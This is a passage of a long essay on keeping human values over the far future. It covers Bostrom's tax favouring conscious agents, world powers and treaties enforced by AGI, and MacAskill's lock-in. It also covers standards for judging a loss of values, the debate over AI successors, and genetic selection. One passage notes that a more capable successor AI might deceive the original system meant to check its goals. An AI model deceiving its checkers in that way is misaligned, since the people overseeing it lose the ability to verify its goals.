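Banning the outsourcing that gives mindless competitors their advantage would be the simplest policy, but it would be expensive, because Bostrom assumes that outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many tasks. He would rather tax it and subsidise eudaemonic agents. Suppose a eudaemonic worker earns 100 a year, a mindless competitor earns 110, and each multiplies in proportion to what it keeps after tax. A tax of 15 leaves the competitor with 95, a 5 per cent disadvantage. A competitor doing work worth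 150 could pay the same tax and carry on, so society would keep the outsourcing it gained most from.

Bostrom accepts that such a competitor would then take over its own line of work. He wants eudaemonic agents to have as many resources as possible in total, and they might have more if mindless machines did some of the work and even owned property. He objects only to competitors that reduce this total. But the tax would need constant attention. If the ordinary competitor's earnings rose from 110 to 120, a tax of 15 would leave it with 105, and it would start to take over again.

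Bostrom gives three reasons not to rely on the market to support eudaemonic agents: theft or unfair laws, changes in preferences, and free riding. Without these problems, a subsidy might be unnecessary because people who value such lives could pay for them with their own money. Governments, similarly, see no special need to tax investment just to encourage people to enjoy spending. Bostrom's tax solves the free-rider problem by making everyone contribute, and it can offset gradual changes in preferences, though not prevent them. It doesn't by itself prevent theft, which requires courts and police that the eudaemonic agents' competitors can't buy. Those competitors would also have an obvious reason to lobby against the tax.

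### Whether control requires a single world power

Bostrom argues that only a singleton could maintain a policy of favouring eudaemonic agents. A country with this policy would give up some productivity, and countries without it would outgrow that country. Selection would no longer favour mindless agents inside the country, but it would favour countries without the policy. A government that expected this might abandon the policy before other countries overtook it. A singleton could accept the lost productivity because it would have no outside competitors.

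How soon the policy becomes a serious disadvantage depends on how much it slows growth. Suppose two powers start with equal wealth, and the policy reduces one power's annual growth from 3 per cent to 2.9 per cent. After 700 years, that power still has about a third of their combined wealth. Bostrom warns that the long-run effects might arrive much sooner in an economy of uploads.

Bostrom counts many arrangements as singletons, which makes his conclusion less drastic than it sounds. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a world dictatorship, an overwhelmingly powerful machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a widely shared moral code that provided for its own enforcement. A permanent treaty that bound every major power would therefore count too. His argument requires an end to the competition that would put anyone following the policy at a disadvantage, whether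 one ruler or many governments end it.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how artificial general intelligence might enforce a treaty. Two countries would build all their military and police machines to obey the treaty, and each would verify that the other had done so. MacAskill thinks this would be possible in principle once researchers could read an AI system's goals from its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Both countries might want the treaty because it would spare them war and economic conflict, though they might not want it to last forever.

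Verification looks like the weakest part of this plan. One concealed army of machines could be enough to break the treaty, and each additional signatory would add places to hide one. Still, the signatories could disagree about what makes life good, as long as they limited the kinds of competition that penalise anyone who pursues it. MacAskill has since turned to the choice of institution, with separate pieces for Forethought in January 2026 on world government and on a global convention to govern an intelligence explosion.

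A strong defensive advantage is a more genuine alternative to a singleton. If defending territory is much easier than conquering it, a slow-growing power can keep what it has without anyone's agreement. MacAskill suggests that star systems might be this easy to defend. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers developed ways to overcome them. The slow-growing power's advantage would have to last until no important weapons were left to invent.

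Even then, it would protect only what a power already held. If settlers could keep any star system they reached first, the powers that had grown fastest beforehand could claim most of the galaxy and hold it indefinitely. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. MacAskill thinks this division could come surprisingly soon after AI began to speed up technological progress. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy beyond it. The major powers would therefore have to agree on a division before the race began, but they might not need a common government afterwards.

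A power that nobody could invade might still lose its values to foreign persuasion or to competition among its own citizens, so it would need something like Bostrom's tax at home. If several such powers each had one, and the unclaimed territory had already been divided, they could remain independent and preserve different values. Bostrom's argument for a singleton therefore depends on a power being able to turn faster growth into control over what others have or what nobody yet owns.

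A singleton might also face outside competition eventually. MacAskill estimates a roughly 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if life on Earth died out. If he is even roughly right, a singleton that began on Earth might one day meet a competitor that was not party to any agreement made here.

### Constitutions that enforce themselves

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could keep a set of values or institutions in force for a very long time. MacAskill retells their argument with a dominant world power that wants to preserve a constitution. This power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It then gives the AGI command of the state, or builds police and military machines that obey the constitution and stop anyone from building machines that don't. It keeps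 copies of the AGI's weights in several places so no single disaster can destroy them all. As later systems learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that those systems still have the original goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution.

Comparing every system with the reloaded original removes one weakness of Chalmers's chain, in which each system compares its successor only with itself, so differences too small to notice can add up over many steps. But the original may be a poor judge of a far more capable successor that tries to deceive it, or of a question its makers never imagined. Madison's ghost could explain what he meant by a citizen, but he would have no ready answer to whether a thousand copies of one citizen should have a thousand votes. The method would also preserve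 any mistake in the original AGI's understanding of the constitution.

Lock-in can allow for change, depending on how it is defined. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson defines lock-in as a point at which the values that control actions stop changing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use a looser definition, under which something becomes locked in when uncertainty about its long-run outcome falls sharply. A society that committed to settling every moral question by open debate could be locked in under this definition even if its values kept changing for a million years, because the commitment would have ruled out many other futures.

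MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An effect qualifies if it could easily have gone another way, if we can expect it to last for a good part of civilisation's lifetime, and if it changes how good we should expect the distant future to be. He expects, as a personal judgement, that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future will be, mostly through routes other than human extinction or a takeover by AI.

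He describes several of these routes in the Forethought essay. Rulers might stop dying. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. Governments might design citizens who sincerely supported them, which would make surveillance unnecessary. A believer might edit her own mind so that no evidence could shake her faith, and people might face social pressure to make their hatred of a political view permanent. If a civilisation discovered nearly everything there was to discover, new inventions would no longer upset the existing order.

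A regime wouldn't need all these powers at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can make themselves secure for ten years, then use those years to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period carries a 10 per cent risk of losing power, the leaders have a 48 per cent chance of surviving seven periods, each twice as long as the last, which together cover 1,270 years. If the periods stay at ten years, the same stretch takes 127 of them, and the chance falls to about 1.5 in a million. A regime's chance of lasting therefore depends on whether it can keep doubling the length of its security without increasing the risk in each period.

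MacAskill's historical examples show that people with power often try to entrench their values. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, which killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But the examples also show that such efforts often fail. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Mass, but Elizabeth I outlawed Mass within a few years. Pol Pot's regime lasted less than four years. MacAskill's case for permanence therefore depends on technology removing what ended earlier regimes, including death, disloyal heirs, revolts and invasions. Technology could plausibly remove each of these separately, but permanence also requires an AGI that reliably pursues a complicated constitution, and nobody has yet shown how to build one.

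### What control might cost

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom points out a danger in removing outside competitors. In the past, when one country adopted policies that stopped growth, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. A singleton would have no neighbour to do this, and new surveillance methods might also protect it from its own citizens. In his essay on evolution, Bostrom also acknowledges that creating a singleton could increase the risk of a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime.

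Control of this kind works by identifying people whose values differ from the approved ones and making sure they don't prosper. Tyrannies treat dissidents the same way, so the method is itself a danger, in addition to the risk that the wrong people might take control of it. MacAskill adds that people who seek supreme power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, so a dictator's values might be much worse than those of a random person. Kindness and fairness could disappear from public life under such a ruler, even if no mindless competitor ever appeared.

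Hanson worries that societies without competition lose the ability to adapt. He writes that unless people find new ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation", civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely. If this holds for a world government, its control over values might last only until its institutions decayed and collapsed. Defenders of lock-in can reply that human institutions decay partly because each generation of officials has different aims from the last, and that an AGI restored from its original weights would not have this problem. But officials who keep the same aims can still follow a bad policy. If a constitution fixed the wrong tax on Bostrom's competitors, for example, the policy would keep failing however faithfully they enforced it.

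Hanson proposes a lighter form of control in *Chalmers Reply #2*. Older generations would save for retirement and leave bequests on condition that younger generations, including machines, preserved particular loyalties. If such contracts became deeply entrenched in legal practice, later generations would hesitate to break them, because doing so might undermine other contracts their society depended on. Hanson considers this far easier and safer than trying to prevent disliked values from ever arising, and says it has many successful historical precedents.

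This is in effect Bostrom's subsidy, privately funded, and it wouldn't need a world government. But the payment secures only behavior, so someone who visits her grandmother to stay in the will may stop caring about her without breaking any contract. Humans might also lose the money. A reader replying to Hanson's post suggests that hyperinflation could wipe out human savings. The same reader imagines 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes machinery, and asks on what basis 10 billion humans could object. The descendants Hanson describes would have to see respect for human contracts as essential to respect for their own, and once humans owned very little, those descendants might find it easy to make an exception.

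Control could also preserve the mistakes of whoever established it. MacAskill cites a remark associated with the physicist Max Planck, that science advances one funeral at a time, and suggests that morality may advance the same way, as the young grow up without their elders' convictions. Parents who could choose their children's moral views might end that process, even if they meant well. If slave owners in 1700 had had this power, their great-grandchildren would have had no doubts about slavery.

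Bostrom thinks a singleton could avoid freezing everything by being a minimal structure that allowed experiments and intervened only when a development threatened its basic laws. MacAskill similarly allows that the values a society preserves might include a procedure for revising them. Somebody would still have to write that procedure and distinguish improvements from the drift it was supposed to prevent. MacAskill also warns that a commitment to a few minimal norms could lead, step by step, to a much more complete lock-in.

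## Which changes in values would count as a loss

Anyone who wants to preserve human values has to tell a loss from an improvement, and people have proposed very different ways of doing so. One example helps to compare them. Suppose that over several generations parents edit romantic love out of their children. Their descendants still have close friends, enjoy sex and adore their own children, but nobody falls in love or feels that anything is missing. They read love poems with interest and are somewhat relieved not to have such feelings themselves.

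### Four standards

By the most conservative standard, a change is a loss if something that people now value disappears. *Alignment and succession: the ideology of successionism*, an essay from the blog No Set Gauge, supports this standard with a parable. A "forest successionist" offers to replace a forest with plastic plants and drones, and promises someone walking there more of everything they list as valuable, including variety, smell, insects and the rustle of leaves. The moral is that people can't define forests, love or happiness well enough to be sure that a substitute with more of every listed property has lost nothing. By this standard, the descendants have lost romantic love even if they don't mind.

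One reader replied that a serious replacement wouldn't be plastic, and imagined a forest with redwood-sized trees, natural handholds for climbing, fireflies and no mosquitoes. Many people would trade at least some existing forests for that one. A strict rule against losing anything people value would also protect the pleasure of revenge, which many people would be glad to lose.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky offered a standard based on how people revise their values. He proposed that a powerful AI should begin by working out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his decision without giving him the diamond he wants. Yudkowsky applies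 the same reasoning to character. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody, then he would not want Steve dead after growing in the way he hopes to.

Yudkowsky trusts a prediction of someone's future wishes less the further it goes. He considers how unpredictable those wishes are, how much they contradict one another, and how hard it would be to explain them to the person today. Different people's wishes count together where they agree, and a strong, settled preference held by 10 per cent might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. At first he also wanted preventing something to require less agreement than bringing it about, but he later doubted whether that rule belonged in the starting procedure.

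By this standard, the end of romantic love is no loss if people would have chosen it after learning and thinking enough, even if the idea appals them now. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and points out that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. He expects something about a good future to horrify us. The test is whether people who still knew love would have agreed on reflection to give it up. Their descendants' contentment can't settle this, because the editing that removed love also helped to make them content. But the people who knew love might never agree with one another, which LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists as a main problem with the proposal. It also reports that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he had published it.

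Others care only that somebody's life goes well. Nina Panickssery, who rejects this view, argues in *Why I am not a successionist* that utilitarianism implies we should accept replacement by an AI that successfully maximises value. On this view, if our descendants are as happy as we are, they have lost nothing that counts, and they may be better off without heartbreak. The disaster would be a world like the one Bostrom describes, with a busy economy but no conscious beings. The weakest form of this standard requires only that some conscious welfare continue, so even a planet of contented mice would meet it.

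Under the least demanding standard, our successors need only be capable. Its best-known source is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Clark (2023) reports in *Import AI 340* that Sutton argued in a talk called *AI Succession* that machines will surpass humans and then replace us as the main force driving progress, and that careful management could give our species a "comfortable retirement". In *The future of AI*, Sutton describes AI as the inevitable next step in the development of the universe, which we should embrace with courage and pride. He thinks some outcomes would be bad, so he doesn't hold the standard in its pure form. But he names no human value that the successors must share, and he seems unlikely to require romantic love.

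The verdicts also depend on how love disappeared and what disappeared with it:

| What must survive | People gave up love after long reflection | Love faded because workers without it earned more | Consciousness disappeared too |
|---|---|---|---|
| The things people now value | Loss | Loss | Greater loss |
| The process of reflection | No loss | Loss, unless people would have chosen it anyway | Loss, unless people would have chosen it anyway |
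| Conscious welfare | No loss if lives are as good | No loss if lives are as good | Total loss |
| Capable successors | No loss | No loss | No loss |

Only someone who cares whether values change through reflection needs to know how a change came about to judge whether it is a loss. Anyone else would consider value drift and deliberate revision equally good or bad if they led to the same values.

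### Whether losing one value can ruin the rest

In the table, love could disappear while everything else stayed. Yudkowsky later argued that losing some values would mean losing others too. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claimed that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless its goals reliably inherit human morals in detail, along with the standards people use to revise them.

His main example is boredom. He imagines a mind with nearly every human value except the wish not to do the same thing again and again. It finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. He also imagines a mind that enjoys feeling that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it really has.

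Yudkowsky argues that a mind could thrive without human boredom, even if boredom evolved because it is useful. Exploring is useful only up to a point. A visitor spending thirty nights in a town might try ten restaurants and eat at the best of them for the other twenty. A mind that wanted only good dinners would do this without ever tiring of the menu. People want novelty for its own sake because of the particular way evolution solved the problem of when to explore. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a thread of comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one participant rated the chance that an evolved alien species would share this kind of boredom as "medium", with pleasure and pain "high" and a sense of humour "low". The participant gave lower odds of pleasure, pain and boredom for an AI built to make paperclips. These ratings are guesses, as another commenter complained.

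Whether the loss of one value is fatal depends on how values combine. In his 2004 paper Yudkowsky illustrated human psychology with a sum of 245 components. If the components were equal and one fell to zero, more than 99 per cent of the sum would remain, whereas their product would be zero. Boredom seems to act like a factor in a product, because a billion repetitions of a wonderful afternoon add little to the first. Romantic love looks more like a term in a sum, since many people live well without it. One commenter in the thread wanted to keep affection, tenderness and intimacy but said "romantic love can go right out of the window with me". Yudkowsky claims only that more than one value is critical, not that all of them are.

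The claim also assumes a mind that pursues its goals with enormous power and thoroughness. A society that forgot to value music might still produce some. *On the fragility of values* argues that human values are easy to spoil while someone is defining them but "reasonably robust" afterwards. Suppose an AI scores worlds from 0 to 100 by everything people value, then adds up to one point for something people find pointless. If it can choose a world worth 100 to us, it will never choose one worth less than 99, because the extra point couldn't make up the difference. Adding a goal with a small weight therefore does little damage, but leaving one out may do a great deal.

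Critics also object that human values already vary. Surveys show that they differ between countries and shift within a lifetime, yet people don't usually find foreign or ancient societies worthless. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay took the same variety to mean that a future could preserve human morals and still horrify a particular human. Both observations count against treating "human values" as one precise target. They are weaker evidence that large changes in values would be harmless, because people in different societies share most of the same emotions and no society has yet had the power to remake the world entirely to suit its own priorities.

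### Power over later generations

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the literary scholar C. S. Lewis argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is the power of some people over others, with nature as the instrument. Contraception and selective breeding, for instance, let the living decide who will exist later and what those people will be like. If one generation gained full control of its descendants through eugenics and psychological conditioning, every later generation would have less power, however many machines it inherited. Even within the controlling generation, a small group would make most of the choices.

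Lewis called this group the Conditioners and thought they would have no standard to choose by. Earlier teachers had passed on a morality that bound them as well as their pupils. The Conditioners would decide what kind of conscience to produce, so they couldn't use conscience to guide the choice. Even if they promised to do what was good for humanity, they would still have to decide what "good" would mean. Lewis concluded that they would follow whichever of their impulses happened to be strongest, and that because those impulses would come from heredity, digestion and chance, blind causes would control humanity just when it seemed to have mastered them.

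The argument works best against designers who have set aside every value they inherited. Parents who remove romantic love because they have seen too much heartbreak are still acting out of compassion, which is an inherited value. Lewis anticipated this reply. He thought reformers who keep one part of traditional morality and throw out the rest have no better authority for the part they keep, although he accepted reform by people who work within a tradition and follow its spirit. Yudkowsky has a very different outlook but takes a similar position. He holds that people can improve on an old rule only by appealing to a higher criterion, which they also have to get from human minds.

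Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) replies to a version of this worry from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who feared that future people would be defenceless against the choices of today's planners. Bostrom found this implausible because later generations will presumably have better technology than ours, so they can make themselves less intelligent or shorter-lived if they prefer. He added that the alternative to parental choice is chance, which gives children cancers and dementia. He wanted individuals and parents to make these decisions, not the state, and he regarded *Brave New World* as the opposite of his proposal because its rulers deliberately stunt people's minds.

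He also distinguished dignity as the moral status that entitles a person to respect from dignity as a kind of excellence that people have in different degrees. He saw no reason why posthumans should lack either. Modern people, with their medicine and writing, might already look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, yet they have not lost their moral status.

Leaving the choice to parents answers Lewis's fear of a small group of designers, at least if parents don't all copy one another. The point about reversal is less convincing when the edit affects what people want. A woman who dislikes the perfect memory her parents gave her has a reason to get rid of it. But if they designed her not to want love, she will see no reason to restore the desire, even if she has the technology to do it.

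### Whether evolved values have any authority

Lewis judged the Conditioners by inherited morality. If natural selection shaped that morality, why should it have authority over whatever comes next? Darwin suggested in *The Descent of Man* that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street turned this thought into an argument against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone feels about them. She asks realists how truths about value are related to the selection pressures that shaped our values. If there is no relation, selection shaped our values without regard to the truth, and they are correct only by an extraordinary coincidence. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and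 letting the wind and tides determine the course.

Realists could instead say that our values are related to moral truths because ancestors who recognised those truths left more descendants. Street thinks biology offers a simpler explanation. Parents who felt they had a reason to feed their children left more descendants because the children got fed. Adding that the reason exists independently of anyone's attitudes explains nothing further. Either way, realists have trouble justifying their confidence in what they value.

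Street herself is an anti-realist. She holds that what is valuable for a person depends on that person's own attitudes, once they are consistent with one another and with the facts, so there is no coincidence to explain. On this view, our values have authority for us because they are ours, and disliking their origins is one more attitude to weigh against the rest. Descendants without romantic love would not be making a mistake, but neither would we if we tried to ensure that they could love.

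David Enoch offered a realist answer in 2010, arguing that survival, or something closely connected with it, is at least somewhat good. Selection favours creatures that value what helps them survive, so if Enoch is right, it would have drawn our beliefs towards the truth without tracking it. Street's supporters reply that he assumes the kind of value judgement that is in doubt. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2012 that reason can discover truths that selection would not have favoured, such as the equal importance of a stranger's welfare. They held that Street's argument undermines many partial attachments but not these truths.

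That form of realism gives little reason to count the disappearance of romantic love as a loss. Love is easy to explain by evolution, since couples who stayed together could raise more children, and setting aside values with such explanations leaves something close to the standard of conscious welfare. Realists also have a reason to listen to a more intelligent successor, because it might see moral truths that we have missed. Anti-realists don't have that reason, although they can still learn facts from it. But a successor's values would also come from training or competition, and a realist would have to ask whether those causes had led it any closer to the moral truth.

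### The argument over AI successors

By 2026 this had become a practical dispute. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a Vox article, describes a gathering of people who think it may be wrong to align AI with human values, and who would hand the world over to machines even if humans died out. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Critics call the view successionism.

Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that succession by AI or augmented humans was inevitable. He reasoned that no authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will figure out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He described succession as a move from replication, in which people can make children without understanding how a mind works, to design. He thought it was up to us whether to regard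 AIs as our offspring and be proud of them.

Patel accepted the four steps but pointed out that kinship guarantees little, since the Nazis were human and nobody would feel comfortable handing power to a future generation of Nazis. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over the world as it is, and that he is open to change because humanity's record is poor. He found it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants. Patel compared this with Russia in the 1900s, where someone tired of the tsar still had good reason to ask what kind of change was being offered.

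Sutton also said that change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with his belief that succession is inevitable, because people can't refuse something that will happen whatever they decide. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports a separate argument of his, that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. That may be true, but treating them decently doesn't require us to hand them control of the future.

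Panickssery prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family, without claiming that value requires a biological body. She would not sterilise her relatives to replace them with "smarter, kinder, happier people". She accepts very gradual change if each generation endorses the next, and might even edit herself, gene by gene, into her own remote descendant, provided she could reflect on every step. One reader objected that having a preference is different from endorsing it, since he has an inborn urge to hurt people who oppose him and works hard to suppress it. Another thought that most people might endorse some form of succession after reflection, and might come to regard having an unenhanced child as abuse. In that case, Yudkowsky's procedure could produce the outcome Panickssery fears.

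Successionists who want more than raw capability have to say what else the successors should have. Daniel Faggella, who calls for a "Worthy Successor", answers with his own term, "potentia". *Alignment and succession* replies that such criteria fail when someone maximises them. For example, complexity, by one standard definition, is greatest in random noise. A reader of the essay defended a gentler version of Faggella's idea, in which life grows more complex while respecting individuals, and wanted people to ask "what type of process do we want to dominate the future?"

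Another reader defended succession by choice, arguing that in fifty years someone might know an AI so compassionate and intelligent that he would rather leave it as his descendant than have children. A third felt no more attached to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of posthuman AI, and did not expect either to share his values more than the other. The third reader's view is a serious challenge to anyone who prefers biological descendants because of their values. If human values will drift anyway, we should compare AI successors with our distant descendants, not with ourselves. The challenge has less force against Panickssery, who values each person in the chain for their own sake.

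Jan Kulveit examined why such ideas spread in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). He argued that AI progress and its dangers are painful to think about, and that an ideology can relieve the pain by presenting humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This is a good reason for people who build AI to distrust their own enthusiasm. But it doesn't show that successionism is false, and the belief that humans will always matter most can also be comforting.

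The two sides are closer on what to do as a last resort. Lavazza and Vilaça propose building silicon successors with human-like dispositions in case Earth becomes uninhabitable for creatures like us. Panickssery also thinks a worthy successor would be worth attempting if extinction were nearly certain, but she objects to choosing replacement when humans could have continued.

Some of her readers discussed dividing territory so that ordinary human life would keep everything within a billion light years and more radical projects would take the rest. That could satisfy people who mainly want to be left alone, but it wouldn't help those who care what happens on the other side of the border. Someone might be unable to accept, for example, that a strict religious community will raise its children to fear leaving it, or that animals will go on suffering in a protected wilderness.

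## Genetic change: selection today and choice by parents

People who prefer biological descendants to AI successors have reason to ask how much those descendants will differ from people alive today. They could differ genetically because some people have more children than others, or because parents begin to choose their children's genes. Geneticists have measured the effect of differences in family size in several countries. Parents have barely begun making such choices, so most of what we can say about their effect comes from calculations.

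### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders predict the effect of selection with a short formula:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the difference between the parents' average for a trait and the population's average, counting each parent once per child. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences. R is the resulting change in the trait's average in the next generation.

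Suppose a questionnaire measures deference to authority, and the population averages 50 points. More deferential people have slightly larger families, so parents average 52 when weighted by their number of children, and the selection differential, S, is 2. If heritability, h², is 0.3, the breeder's equation gives a response, R, of 0.6, and the children average 50.6. The other 1.4 points are lost because much of what made the parents deferential was not genetic. In the Price equation, S is the selection term and the lost 1.4 points belong to the transmission term. The breeder's equation leaves out everything else that affects transmission, such as schools, friends and laws, which is a serious omission when the trait is a value.

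Researchers often estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins' answers correlate at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.45, doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.3. Twin studies of political attitudes have typically produced figures of around 0.4. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) cites estimates between 0.24 and 0.76 for Americans' desires, ideals and expectations about having children. Such figures apply only to the population and time studied. They also describe general leanings, such as a tendency to be religious, rather than specific doctrines such as Methodism.

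### Selection measured in living people

A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States* (Beauchamp, 2016) compared several such scores with family size among Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. People with higher scores for education had fewer children. Beauchamp estimated that selection was reducing the genetic component of schooling by about a month and a half per generation, and warned against projecting this figure over more than one generation.

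*Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong, Frigge and colleagues, 2017) used a much larger sample of 109,120 Icelanders and a nearly complete national genealogy. A woman whose genetic score for education was one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, and a man 0.054 fewer, mainly because people with higher scores started having children later. When children born to mothers aged 21 or younger were excluded, there was no link between a woman's score and her number of children.

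Schooling itself did not explain the pattern. Among women with only the compulsory ten years of education, those with higher scores still had fewer children. Men with more education had slightly more children, but men with higher scores had fewer. Kong and colleagues suggest that the score partly reflects a tendency to plan ahead and wait for rewards, though they did not measure planning directly. If they are right, selection is acting on a trait that affects how people pursue nearly everything they value.

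The average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. The score explains only 3.74 per cent of the variation in education, so Kong and colleagues also estimated the decline in the full genetic component, which they assumed would explain 30 per cent, and got 0.028 standard deviations per decade. If this rate held for 300 years, the average Icelander would have the genetic propensity for education of someone at about the 20th percentile today. The assumption of a constant rate is weak, since Kong and colleagues expect both the size and the direction of the effect to change with social conditions.

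Over the period covered by one study, the environment affected IQ far more than genetic change did. The estimated genetic effect was a loss of about 0.3 IQ points per decade, whereas measured scores elsewhere had risen by about 3 points per decade between 1932 and 1978. Courtiol, Tropf and Mills (2016) called their commentary on Beauchamp's results *When genes and environment disagree*. The age at which women have children also changed in the opposite direction to selection. According to *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, selection strongly favours women who start early, yet women in Europe and the United States started markedly later in the second half of the twentieth century.

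Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui found a similar pattern in 409,629 British people in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (2022). Genetic scores that predicted higher earnings, education and health also predicted fewer children, especially among poorer people, younger parents and people without a live-in partner. Their explanation is that people who could earn more lose more wages when they spend time on children. A higher income also makes children easier to afford, but this effect seems to be weaker overall.

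Hugh-Jones and Edwards (2024), in *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans*, tested 68 scores in 8,827 white Americans. They used participants' number of siblings to measure selection in the parents' generation, and number of grandchildren to measure it in the children's generation. The direction of selection was fairly consistent across all three generations, which is evidence against the idea that the welfare programmes of the 1960s caused it. They estimated a loss of about 0.6 IQ points per generation, which they called a guess.

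Their list included scores for religious attendance, openness, tolerance of risk and satisfaction with family, which are closer to values than IQ is. None of these was among the five scores with a statistically clear link to family size (age at first birth, education, attention-deficit disorder, self-rated health and having ever smoked). This is only weak evidence that selection isn't changing values, because the sample was small for this purpose and scores for personality and attitudes are poor predictors.

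### Whether large families will inherit the Earth

If the desire for large families is partly genetic, selection ought to raise the birth rate. Suppose half of all women have one child and half have three. The average woman has two children, but three-quarters of the children are in the larger families, so the average child comes from a family of 2.5. The difference between these two averages, half a child, is called the selection differential.

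Collins and Page applied the breeder's equation to fertility in countries that have already moved from large families to small ones. They assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern produced when births occur independently at a constant average rate. Under that assumption, the average fertility of parents, weighted by how many children each has, is always exactly one child above the population average. They chose a heritability of 0.3, so average fertility rises by about 0.3 children per woman each generation, and a country at 1.5 would return to the replacement level of 2.1 in two generations. Their median projection for the end of the century was a world fertility of 2.21 and a population of 12.4 billion, compared with 1.82 and 11.3 billion in the standard model they adapted.

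If applied to the past, this model would have predicted decades of rising fertility in rich countries, but fertility fell in most of them. Collins and Page acknowledge that new ways of living could delay or reverse the rise. The Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition* finds their conclusion plausible but notes the model's "strong assumptions". *Heritable fertility is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth* objects that fertility is falling even in high-fertility groups, and that imperfect inheritance may prevent such groups from raising the total.

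In a hypothetical population, women in a high-fertility group average 2.4 children, and half of those children adopt the habits of everyone else. Women outside the group average 1.4 children, and a tenth of those children join it. The population eventually shrinks by about 18 per cent per generation, although the high-fertility group has more than enough children to replace itself.

Collins and Page do not try to say which traits would spread. A rise in fertility might come from a stronger love of children, or from carelessness about contraception. Bostrom expected selection to produce a direct desire for offspring if conditions stayed the same, but we couldn't tell from the birth rate alone whether it had.

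The economist Robert Rowthorn made a more specific prediction in *Religion, fertility and genes* (Rowthorn, 2011), using a model of a gene that makes people more likely to become or remain religious. *Models of Cultural Niche Construction with Selection and Assortative Mating* restates his assumptions that culture alone determines family size, that religious people have more children, and that people marry only within their own group.

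Many children may leave the religion, but those who carry the gene take it into the secular population. Some of their descendants are then drawn back to religion and have larger families. Collins, in *Heritability of religion and fertility*, reports that the gene spread to most of the population within 20 generations (500 years, at 25 years per generation) even when half the members left. If religious people had two or three times as many children as others, large changes took five to ten generations. If they had only 1.3 times as many, a rare gene could take several hundred generations to become predominant.

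The gene spreads because carriers end up religious more often than non-carriers. Suppose religious people average 3 children and others 1.5. If half of carriers and 30 per cent of non-carriers are religious as adults, carriers average 2.25 children and non-carriers 1.95. A gene passed on intact would then rise from 1 per cent of the population to half in about 32 generations, or 800 years, even though half its carriers in every generation were secular.

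Rowthorn speculated that such genes might also make secular people more conservative and more obedient to authority, since twin research had linked these traits to religiosity. Churches could then shrink even as the dispositions that once supported them became more common. Collins asked whether reports of growing conservatism among young people were an early sign of this, but they almost certainly weren't, because even Rowthorn's fast cases take several generations. No single gene for religiosity is known, and the family-size gap would have to persist for centuries in societies where religion and family life have changed within decades.

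### Choosing among embryos

Parents could change their children's genes much faster than this. In polygenic embryo screening, a clinic fertilises several eggs, removes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. A company calculates polygenic scores, and the parents decide which embryo to implant.

They can choose only among the embryos they have, all of which are siblings. If parents pair up at random for a trait, differences between siblings account for about half of the genetic variation in the population. The expected advantage of the top-scoring embryo over the average one is

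gain = kσr/√2

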